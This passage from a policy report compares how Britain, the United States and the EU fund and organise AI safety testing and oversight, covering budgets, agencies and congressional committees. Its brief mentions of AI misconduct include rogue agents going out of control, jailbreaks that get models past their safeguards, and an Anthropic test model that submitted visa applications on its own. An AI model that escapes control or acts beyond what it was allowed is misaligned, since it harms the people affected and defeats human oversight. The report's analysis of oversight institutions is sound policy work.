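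AISI also funds outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million and a limit of £200,000 per project, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply for work on the misuse of AI, the protection of critical systems, or human control of autonomous systems. AISI promised to announce the winners within 12 weeks, which is quick for a public research funder.

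The Alignment Project is larger. It funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with foreign, corporate and charitable partners and about £15 million in initial funding. Some of the money comes from the partners, so adding the project's total to AISI's budget would overstate what the Treasury pays.

### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

A second British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds AI safety research with a larger budget that covers more years. Its program directors choose high-risk projects to fund in many sciences. Its first budget was £800 million over five years, and the 2025 Spending Review promised at least a further £1 billion for the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). DSIT later planned a total of £1.22 billion,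 with annual funding rising from £220 million in 2026–27 to £400 million in 2029–30.

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 with £59 million to spend over several years. The program aims to replace some testing with mathematical proof. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the setting where an AI system will work, such as an electricity grid, and specify precisely what must not happen there. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the grid would stay within those limits. A much simpler computer program, which people can inspect, would check the proof before anyone used the proposal.

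Such a proof could cover situations that no tester had thought to try. But a proof about a simplified model of a grid doesn't guarantee anything about events that the model leaves out. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can write such mathematical models and limits for open-ended tasks like answering questions or running a company's computers. AISI could hardly fund this work, because it needs answers about a new AI model within weeks, while ARIA can wait several years to learn whether the idea works.

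ARIA also shows that a new agency may be slow to spend a multi-year budget. DSIT's figures imply that ARIA spent about £31 million on research in 2024–25, compared with a revised budget of £183.7 million for the following year. A slow start may be sensible for an agency that has to recruit program directors before it can choose projects, but it makes the announced total a poor guide to how much research is under way in the early years.

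### The October 2026 package

The Budget divided its money for AI security among several bodies, most of them new:

- AISI gets the additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.
- A National AI Biosecurity Initiative gets £165 million. Of this, £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.
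- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, will house a £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre. The center will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- A National Cyber Shield gets £60 million for its first phase, which will develop AI agents for cyber defense. That includes £25 million for a fund open to British companies.
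- A National Agentic Security Unit gets £40 million to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security (2026).

These sums come to £455 million. techUK's total for AI security is "£415m+" because its list leaves out the agentic unit. Professional Security also mentions £154 million for cyber defenses, but that figure may well include the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability center, so adding it could count the same money twice. HM Treasury gave no period for any of the first four items, so nobody can yet turn the package into a yearly budget.

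HM Treasury's announcement does not name a single body to coordinate the package, though some links between agencies already exist. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and a partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Two weeks before the Budget, Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reported that the NCSC and AISI were also helping to work out how the country should respond to serious incidents with autonomous agents.

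The agentic unit now has a budget for nearly the same task. Responding to an incident with a rogue agent requires both AISI's knowledge of how the models behave and the NCSC's knowledge of how to handle a network attack, within hours. Ministers will have to decide which body takes charge. The biosecurity lab is at an even earlier stage, and details of its remit and operations had not yet emerged when Eastern Eye published *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

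Companies contribute to the lab in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits, which are prepaid use of their models, while Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will provide expertise and research support. On paper, the credits could be worth twice the lab's public funding, but £200 million is a maximum, and the credits presumably cost the companies much less to supply than they charge customers. The lab also cannot use the credits to pay salaries or buy access to a competitor's models.

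The gift also creates a conflict of interest, because AISI tests models from the same two companies. Giving the credits to a different body reduces the conflict, but the government will still have a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

### How much larger AISI is than CAISSI

Published comparisons put AISI's budget at anywhere from about six to about ten times CAISSI's. Most of the spread comes from the choice of year and from what people count as CAISSI's budget, which is $10 million by Congress's figure, $11 million by NIST's and about $15 million with a loan. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the ratios are:

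| AISI's yearly budget | In dollars | Against $10 million | Against $11 million | Against $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (plan from 2026–27) | $80.5 million | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| £66 million (2025–26, first allocation) | $88.6 million | 8.9 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| £69 million (2025–26, revised) | $92.6 million | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| £100 million (if the £120 million covers three years) | $134.2 million | 13.4 | 12.2 | 8.9 |

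Transformer's "almost six times" is consistent with comparing £66 million to $15 million, and the Associated Press's one-eighth with comparing $10 million to £60 million. Getting a ratio of ten requires either rounding up from 9.3 or counting part of the new money. The exchange rate matters less, since a change of ten cents to the pound moves the ratio of £60 million to $10 million by 0.6.

These ratios could soon be out of date. If Congress grants CAISI the $27 million the President requested for fiscal 2027, AISI's £60 million will be three times CAISI's budget, and £100 million would be five times.

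The two offices also differ in how much of the work supporting tests they do themselves. The rest of NIST's AI program funds measurement research and standards that support CAISI's testers. AISI's £60 million is only 1.4 times the $56.0 million for NIST's whole AI program. That comparison overstates the American effort, since much of NIST's program has little to do with frontier models, but the usual comparison with CAISI alone leaves out the support CAISI gets from the rest of NIST. For testing alone, eight to one fairly describes the 2026 spending plans as they stood before the October Budget.

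### How much the settlement explains

The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the new plans as the first multi-year research budget since 2022 and said they gave greater long-term security and ability to plan. This is plausible for AISI, which can now offer a specialist a three-year post with some confidence. But DSIT's figures for staff and tests run only to March 2026, so they don't show the effect of the four-year settlement, which began in April. In the preceding year, AISI had a one-year allocation, which DSIT published after the year had started.

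The promise of £240 million may have helped AISI recruit from June 2025 on, before any of the money arrived, but AISI had already hired staff and tested models before the promise was made. Britain also doesn't need a multi-year settlement to avoid American-style shutdowns, because the Vote on Account covers the start of each year even when a department has only a one-year budget. Some of the apparent benefit of long-term funding therefore comes from the government's control of the Commons.

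AISI had advantages besides its multi-year settlement. It could pay technical staff more than the civil service normally does, which matters when competing with AI companies for them. Ministers in both Conservative and Labour governments supported it, while CAISSI lost two directors in 2026 alone. AISI also had several times as much money per year, and a yearly appropriation of $80 million might have helped CAISSI as much as a four-year promise. With one institute and so many differences, nobody can separate the effect of the settlement from the effects of these other advantages.

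AISI's access to models depends on goodwill. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until US labs had done their own testing, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). AISI's budget was secure until 2030, but that gave it no power to demand access. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that by October 12 the British government had worked with the developers and the US government to resolve the problem, and AISI was evaluating the newest models.

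AISI has no statutory powers, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Its money therefore pays for evaluation and research but not for oversight. The government said in October that it would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even the proposed duty to report incidents might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack, not to the company whose model carried it out.

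## US agencies that share AI safety work without sharing a budget

CAISSI is one of at least six US government bodies that work on AI safety, and Congress funds the six through four separate appropriations bills. Presidents have tried to coordinate them through an interagency committee, a testing taskforce and, since October 2026, a "Super Intelligence Force". None of these came with a budget for the joint work. The Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, assembled more than $5 billion from many agencies, but not for safety.

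### Who does what

- **NIST** designs tests and standards. Its main safety program is CAISSI, with $10 million a year. The money comes from the bill for commerce, justice and science.
- **The National Science Foundation (NSF)** pays university researchers, with money from the same bill. Its most direct safety program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, looks for ways to guarantee that a system that learns from data will behave safely. NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in 2023, with support from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.
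- **The Energy Department** runs 17 national laboratories and much of the government's supercomputing. Its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to check whether chatbots reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Both get their money from the energy and water bill.
- **The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)** funds high-risk research for the Pentagon from the defense bill. Its AI Quantified program looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work and when it will fail.
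- **The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)** helps protect civilian networks, utilities and hospitals. In 2023 it and Britain's NCSC published guidelines on building AI systems securely. CISA depends on the homeland security bill.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to share what it knows about foreign threats with AI developers and defense companies. Its budget is classified, and most of it is in the defense bill.

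These agencies publish much more about their AI spending than about their AI safety spending. The table shows figures from *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing that July.

| Agency and purpose | Amount | Kind of money | For safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, all AI work | $56.0 million | Enacted, fiscal 2026 | Partly, through CAISSI |
| NIST, all AI work | $73.0 million | Requested, fiscal 2027 | Partly, through CAISSI |
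| NSF, all AI research | $655.2 million | Requested, fiscal 2027 | No separate figure |
| Energy Department, preparing scientific data for AI | $150 million | Provided by a 2025 law | No |
| NNSA, AI for national security | $115 million | Provided by a 2025 law | No separate figure |

The NNSA's funding is more than ten times CAISI's yearly budget, but it is for using AI to speed up national security work, and testing commercial models is at most a small part of that.

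NSF's AI request is lower than its 2025 plan, and the agency gave no estimate for 2026. The President also wants to cut NSF's total budget from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. NSF expects it could then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. The cut would affect AI safety research even if NSF kept its safety program open, because many safety projects compete in the general pool. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026 and may reject this one.

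### One program, four bills

Suppose the government wanted to test whether new models could attack the electricity grid. NIST would design the test, and an Energy Department laboratory would supply a replica of the grid's control systems. CISA knows which utilities are exposed, and the NSA knows what foreign hackers have tried. If each agency needed $10 million, the program would cost $40 million.

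Each of the four bills has a House subcommittee and a Senate subcommittee, so eight subcommittees would each consider one $10 million piece and none would vote on the full $40 million. If each piece had an 80% chance of approval and the four decisions were independent, the chance of getting all four would be 41%. A determined President or party leader can improve the odds by pushing for all four at once. But a subcommittee chair who cuts one piece may not know that the other three depend on it.

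The funding bills also pass at different times. When funding lapsed in February 2026 at parts of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, NIST already had its money for the year. A joint project can lose one partner during a lapse while the others keep working.

The Economy Act of 1932 gives agencies a partial way around this by letting one pay another for services, so NIST could hire a national laboratory to run a test. NIST would have to pay from its own budget, though, which suits a single contract better than a permanent program. Agencies have less freedom to share the costs of a joint body, because annual spending acts have long barred them from jointly funding interagency councils and committees unless a statute specifically allows it. There is an exception for projects of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body through which the President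 coordinates research.

### Committees that guard their territory

Congress divides policy work among committees much as it divides spending. The House Science Committee writes laws for NIST and NSF, while other committees cover commerce, the armed forces, homeland security and intelligence. A select committee on AI could look at all of these areas together. The idea came up again after the November 2026 elections, when Democrats won both chambers.

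In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined to rule out a select panel. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Semafor reporting that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel in November to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

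Republicans had the same argument over committee jurisdiction. In February 2025, Jay Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for a select committee and that existing committees feared "we want to steal their jurisdiction away". He denied wanting to do so. When House Democrats set up their own AI commission that December, they avoided the problem by making the senior Democrats on the science and commerce committees ex officio co-chairs, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025).

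Each committee oversees only its own agencies, so somebody has to notice when two agencies pay for the same test or when none does. Committee leaders do have reasonable objections to a new panel. Their staff already know the agencies, and a new panel would need months to learn what the science committee knows about NIST. A second set of hearings would also take up more of the same few officials' time.

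In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. A caucus is a voluntary group with no power over bills, so it takes no authority from committee chairs. Even a select committee wouldn't change who controls funding unless the House also changed its rules on appropriations. It could hold hearings on the whole $40 million grid program, but the eight subcommittees would still decide the funding for each part.

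### The interagency committee and the crosscut

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created an AI office within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and an interagency committee to coordinate work across the executive branch. OSTP's director leads the committee with an official from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, which take turns each year. The committee writes a research plan and proposes a coordinated budget to OMB.

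That proposal is only advice. OMB can change it, each agency negotiates its own request, and Congress then splits the result among its subcommittees. OSTP has little to bargain with. Its appropriation was about $8 million in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the President requested the same amount for 2027 to pay for 33 full-time staff. OSTP also has to cover all other areas of science and carry out the administration's AI Action Plan.

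The government reports AI research spending in a yearly crosscut for computing research, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program. NSF's part of the whole program is $821.3 million in the 2027 request. The crosscut sorts spending into fields such as AI, robotics and cybersecurity but has no field for safety, so readers cannot use it to work out what the government spends on AI safety.

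A new safety column would be easy to add but hard to fill in. A project to make image recognition more reliable in bad weather could count as safety research or as ordinary engineering. If budgets depended on how projects were classified, agencies would have a reason to relabel existing ones. A narrower column, for work on dangerous capabilities and human control of advanced models, would be easier to check.

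OSTP has more influence when OMB joins in, because an agency can ignore an adviser more easily than the office that decides on its budget request. In July 2026 the heads of the two offices, Michael Kratsios and Russ Vought, jointly told science agencies what to emphasize in their fiscal 2028 budget requests and gave them 90 days to plan new funding practices, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The same approach would work for AI safety if a President chose to make it a priority.

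### The $300 million request

In his fiscal 2025 budget, published in March 2024, President Biden tried to bypass the yearly appropriations bills by requesting $300 million in mandatory funding for agencies to address major AI risks and use AI for the public good. Mandatory funding comes from a separate law, so one vote could have funded several agencies together.

Congress never passed such a law. Republicans controlled the House, an election was eight months away, and mandatory funding would have reduced the appropriators' control.

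The method worked a year later for a different purpose, when a Republican Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025. The act contained the $150 million for scientific data and the $115 million for the NNSA, a total of $265 million for AI at the Energy Department alone. That was almost as much as Biden had requested for the whole government. Republicans used reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Mandatory money can therefore fund several agencies at once, but usually only when one party controls both chambers and wants the program.

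### The testing taskforce and Claude Mythos

In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, with the testing center at NIST as chair. The other members were from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce was to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security risks, and each agency would lend its own experts and equipment.

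The taskforce was quick to set up because it needed no new law or appropriation. It also gave a small civilian office access to people with security clearances. But the chair could not order a laboratory to lend a biologist, and could pay for one only from the center's own $10 million. Such a taskforce depends on its members having staff to spare, and they are likely to have the fewest in an emergency, when the tests matter most.

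Anthropic's Claude Mythos created such an emergency for the government in 2026. CAISSI's tests apparently had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls, even though CAISSI is part of that department. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a legal power that officials could use immediately, while CAISSI had only its knowledge of the models. More money for testing would not have changed that unless someone had decided beforehand which test results should lead to which action.

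Before then, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, had urged Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) to authorize the center, raise its funding and give it "interagency levers". Such a lever could be a legal duty for other agencies to supply staff, or a fund from which the center pays them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*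 (Carter, 2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as one.

None of the four leaders comes from NIST, NSF or the Energy Department. The choice of Clayton fits a wider shift. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Kupor may be able to help the testers, because his office oversees the hiring rules that make it hard for agencies to compete with AI companies for staff.

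*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to report to the President. The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. It will cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The force is commissioning a separate study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

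The charter, as the press has described it, gives the force no budget and no power to move other agencies' money. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported that the force would look for improvements under existing authorities. Individual members do influence spending. By law, Clayton puts together the main intelligence budget, and DARPA reports to Michael. They could shift some of their own agencies' spending toward AI testing but could not give any of it to NIST without permission from Congress.

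The report will also come too late for the next regular budget round. Work on the fiscal 2028 budget began before the force existed, and the President's request is due on February 1, 2027. If the White House meets that date, new spending that the force recommends would have to wait for the fiscal 2029 request and could start in October 2028. The President could include that spending in the fiscal 2028 request by sending the request late, as he did in 2026, or by amending it.

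For now, the force relies on companies to pay for much of the checking. On December 3 its members met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This costs the government almost nothing, but an auditor hired by the company under an accord without legal force is a weak substitute for an official inspector. The next President could quickly abolish the force, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

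### How the Genesis Mission assembled $5 billion

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He told the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools, aiming to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's head of science, directs the mission. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council.

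Kovac (2026) pointed out in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the Genesis Mission had no defined budget at first. On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Datasets that agencies already own may therefore count toward the mission, along with new grants.

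AIP reported some of the parts:

| Contributor | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | For the first research awards |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 money, "on track" to be committed |
| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 money, not yet appropriated |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Estimate for the next few years |
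| Companies and other partners | Over $800 million | Pledged, partly in kind |

The federal items come to about $1.85 billion, well short of $5 billion, and the largest depends on an appropriation that Congress had not passed by the end of November. The partners' contributions are separate from the federal commitments and include computing credits, access to models and expertise, and some direct funding, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). Google's share, for example, is $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

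Each agency committed money and other resources from its own budget to a common list of research challenges, instead of pooling the $5 billion in one account, so the White House did not have to ask eight subcommittees for a new program. The mission also had advantages that TRAINS lacked. The President had ordered it, one official ran it, the Energy Department already had the supercomputers, and the 2025 law had funded the data preparation. Each agency could also choose challenges that served its existing work, such as childhood cancer for the health department and weapons parts for the Pentagon.

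Cuts elsewhere made Genesis more attractive to researchers. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, reported for NPR that Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the federal program behind his grant was ending. He then applied to Genesis and won funding. Kratsios told Congress that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, in a year when he expected total federal research funding to fall. Part of the money is therefore a transfer from other research.

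Little of it seems to go to AI safety. The White House listed 18 challenges, and none is about testing AI models or keeping them under human control. The closest two, on detecting biological threats and tracing nuclear material, use AI as a tool. NIST takes part, but its director described its contribution as applying AI to manufacturing and cybersecurity. Some of the first 278 projects may study how reliable their own AI systems are, which would count as safety research under a broad definition.

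A similar program for safety would need far less than $5 billion. The President's requested increase for CAISI, $16 million, is about 0.3% of that. But agencies joined Genesis because it offered them faster progress on work they already had to do. Testing models from another department or a private company gives an agency no such benefit, so a President who wanted a safety version would probably have to order agencies to contribute or find new money to pay them.

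## The European AI Office and the EU's seven-year budget

The European AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers, fine them and test their models. It had about 145 staff when those powers took effect, fewer than 40 of whom worked on the most capable models. The EU had set its spending limits for 2021–2027 before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the law that the Office enforces. The Commission has therefore had to staff and fund the Office with posts and money intended for other work.

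### Ceilings for seven years, budgets for one

The EU calls its long-term budget the multiannual financial framework. The framework divides spending into broad categories, called headings, and sets a ceiling for each heading in each of the seven years. All 27 member governments have to agree to it, and the European Parliament has to consent. The current framework dates from December 17, 2020.

The EU provides the money through annual budgets that must fit under the ceilings. The Commission drafts each budget, and Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments meet, decide the actual sums. The Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) lists €192.9 billion in commitments, the spending the EU may agree to, and €202.6 billion in payments. Parliament and the Council have until the end of 2026 to adopt the budget, according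 to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*. If they miss that deadline, the EU can keep spending about one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, so a late budget does not close offices as it can in the United States.

The EU's seven-year budget sets ceilings for whole headings, each worth billions of euros, and none is specific to the AI Office. The office's share depends on how the Commission moves money within a heading and on the annual budget vote. In Britain, by contrast, a multi-year settlement gives a department its own total.

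### Where the Office's money comes from

The Office draws mainly on two parts of the EU budget:

- **Commission administration** pays the permanent officials.
- **Digital Europe**, a program for supercomputing, cybersecurity and AI, pays most of the other staff through a line for support costs. A second line, for AI projects, covers some of the Office's operating costs.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, would receive €12.8 billion in the 2027 draft budget. That figure covers research in every field and does not separate out AI safety. The European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), includes its most recent staffing plan for the Office, which charges no posts to the research budget lines.

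These lines also pay for many other things, so no single figure for the Office corresponds to AISI's £60 million a year. The 2025 proposal allows a rough estimate of the payroll, because it budgets about €101,000 a year for each contract employee or expert on loan from a national government, and €188,000 for each official. At those rates, 145 people would cost between €15 million and €27 million a year. The figure is probably nearer the lower end, since the Commission originally planned to hire four external staff for every official.

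### How the Commission staffed an office it had not planned

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected national authorities to do nearly all the enforcement. It estimated that the EU institutions would need 10 people, whom it could move from other work. In December 2023, Parliament and the Council agreed on a central office with far more tasks. The Commission then raised its estimate to 100 people from 2025 onward.

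The EU budget's heading for administration had no room for the AI Office's staff, because the EU had set its ceiling on the assumption that the Commission's staff would not grow. The European Commission's *Draft Amending Budget No 1 to the General Budget 2024* (2024) describes how the Commission would instead transfer 20 officials from other departments and hire 80 external staff. To pay the 80, the Commission proposed changing the notes attached to Digital Europe's support line so that the line could cover their salaries. The amending budget raised the EU's commitments for 2024 by €5.8 billion, mostly for Ukraine, but added no money for the AI Office.

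Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would redistribute Digital Europe's money and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission could not easily satisfy both concerns, because every salary paid from Digital Europe left less for its cybersecurity and supercomputing projects.

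The 2025 proposal used the same method. It gave the Office more AI systems to supervise, which the Commission estimated would take 53 full-time staff. The Office could find 15 internally and would need to hire 38. The Commission planned to pay for external staff from Digital Europe's administrative budget in 2026 and from the budget line that funds AI projects in 2027.

| Plan | Staff needed | Added cost | How the Commission planned to pay |
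|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposal, 2021 | 10 | None | Move existing posts |
| Agreed AI Act, December 2023 | 100 from 2025 | No new money | 20 officials moved, 80 external staff paid from Digital Europe |
| Amending proposal, November 2025 | 53 more | €4.1 million in 2026, €7.7 million in 2027 | 15 staff moved, 38 hired with Digital Europe money |

These are small sums for the EU. The €7.7 million is about 0.004% of the commitments in the 2027 draft budget, and in 2024 the heading that contains Digital Europe had €104.6 million unallocated under its ceiling. The main obstacles were the Commission's promise not to grow and the lack of spare money under the one heading that normally pays for staff.

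### How many people supervise frontier models

Counts of the Office's staff vary by date and by the units included. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Later counts of the unit are slightly lower. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37.

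A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units together had 71 people, about half the Office, and that the Commission expected about 40 more positions to become available in them during 2027. The Office's other units do work such as promoting AI research and innovation. At the end of July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people. The 2025 proposal has the same number, and these jobs may largely overlap with the 40 positions expected in 2027.

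### What Brussels supervises and what it leaves to the states

The Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

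If OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, for example, the Office supervises both, but if a bank uses the same model to assess loan applications, a national authority supervises the bank's system. The amended law also leaves some systems to member states even when one company builds both the model and the system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists these exceptions, which include AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules and AI for police, border control and the courts.

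It is unclear how many of the 27 states now have an authority that can do this work. States were supposed to name one by August 2, 2025. That November, the Commission gave delays in naming authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as lending, and Euronews (2025) reported that it partly blamed the states. Ireland supported a German suggestion to give states more time to settle their supervisory structures or to temporarily hold off legal action against them, according to comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026). The last of those comments dates from early March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

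A government can name an authority without giving it more staff. Each government pays for its own authorities out of its national budget, so the EU's spending ceilings neither protect nor limit that money. A government may add the work to an existing regulator's duties or divide it among several regulators. A telecommunications regulator, for example, already has engineers and lawyers but may know little about medical devices or software used in hiring. Without new money, it may have to take people off its other duties.

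The Commission cited the shortage of specialists as a reason to put more AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. It estimated that the new tasks would require 53 people in Brussels, about as many as two specialists in each of the 27 member states. A single group can divide the work by expertise, which 27 separate pairs could hardly do, but a central office knows less about local hospitals, employers and schools.

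### The first requests for information

The Commission can interview a model developer's employees, order safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A company that refuses to hand over information or give access to a model risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, more than 20 times the AI Office's estimated yearly payroll. The Office would have to defend such a fine in court against a company that can afford a much larger legal team.

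The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within four weeks of gaining the power to do so. Mondaq dates them to August 29, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Those companies had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

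The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but requests to model developers rest on an article of the AI Act that lets the Commission require documents and fine companies that refuse. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply.

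### Whether the Office can use its powers

Sending a developer a request for documents takes little staff time, but checking the answers takes more, particularly if the developer claims that its own tests found no serious danger. Someone at the Office then has to understand the tests well enough to notice what they left out, and perhaps repeat them on the model.

The Office has had trouble hiring people to lead this work. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the entire Office also ran the unit. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes the slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. The €101,000 budgeted for an external employee has to cover other costs besides salary,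 and AI companies can offer much higher pay.

The AI Office has still recruited some specialists, including staff from Oxford, Google and AISI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office can also call on outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model, supports the Commission's digital department. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the Office on general-purpose models.

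Expert advice cannot replace engineers who can spend weeks testing a model. Outside contractors could do some of the testing, but the 2025 proposal lists only €0.5 million a year in operating costs for the Office's new tasks. The Commission may also pay for testing of general-purpose models under other contracts.

Outside estimates of the staff needed are several times the present number. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the Commission filled all 40 extra positions in 2027, the two enforcement units would have about 111 people, some of whom would work on other rules.

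A smaller team might still manage if it concentrated on the few companies at the frontier. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that wants the Commission to use its powers early, recommended this in an interview for Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. With 37 people and ten developers, the safety unit would have nearly four people per developer. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does not have to defend fines. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology also warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. Following her advice would spread the Office's small staff over more kinds of risk.

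### The budget for 2028–2034

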